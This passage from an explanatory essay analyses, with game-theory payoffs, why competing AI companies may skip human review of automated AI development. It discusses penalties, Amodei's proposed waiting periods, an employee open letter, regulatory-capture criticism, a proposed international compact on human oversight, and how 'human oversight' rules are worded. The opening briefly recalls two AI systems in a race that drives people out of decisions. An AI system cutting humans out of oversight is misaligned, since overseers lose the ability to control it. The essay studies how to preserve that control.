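If competition drives people out of decisions, those who want to keep them have to change what competitors gain by removing them. Two AI companies deciding whether to wait for human review may be in the same position as the two AI systems that recruited patients for rival trials. In that position, each company scores 3 if both wait and 2 if both skip the review, but a company that skips it alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 1, so both skip it. With a 2-point penalty for skipping, each company does better by waiting, scoring 3 rather than 2 if its rival waits and 1 rather than 0 if its rival skips.

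Weaker measures could work if the companies are more afraid of an accident. If being the only one to skip the review were worth only 2.5 points, each company would prefer to wait as long as it knew the other was waiting too. The companies would then need reliable information about each other, but not the threat of a penalty.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark puts the number of signatories at about 1,337. The letter imposes no penalty on anyone, so it does not directly change competitive incentives. But it shows that many of the people doing the work would like to slow down together. If their employers feel the same, tools for checking on rivals would matter a great deal.

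Some of the employers say they do. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown. However, they risk little by supporting it publicly, and each would still have to trust the others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require frontier companies to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and have evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

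The waiting period affects the human role most directly, because it gives reviewers time that Drexler assumed they would not need to take. It also puts a company that waits alone at a disadvantage. If models keep improving at the rate *TasteVal* found, a rival's best model would become nearly twice as efficient at choosing experiments in 90 days. This estimate is rough, because a company that waits can still do research with its older models, but it suggests why Amodei wants a law. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own as an experiment. At the same rate of improvement, a rival would gain an advantage of about 11 per cent in that time.

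Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay by one company gives its own staff more time for security and alignment, but it barely slows the race, so staff at other companies still have too little time for that work.

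David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company makes the proposal. It applies best to duties that large firms can afford more easily than small ones, and less to a waiting period imposed only on companies with much stronger models. It also doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because a rule can favour the companies that asked for it and still stop them from skipping human review. A more serious weakness is that an American law might not restrain foreign developers, and every company could cite that foreign competition as a reason to weaken the law.

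In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A shared rule would address competition from foreign rivals if governments enforced it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so for now the pledge carries no penalty.

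The wording of a rule requiring human oversight matters as much as its enforcement. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that requirements for "human oversight" risk writing vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into the rules. Requiring Aguirre's five abilities would be stricter, because a company would have to show that the people in charge understand the system well enough to change its goals or stop it. Requiring only a human decision maker would barely reduce the incentive to hurry, since a company could comply by employing someone to approve a plan every three seconds.
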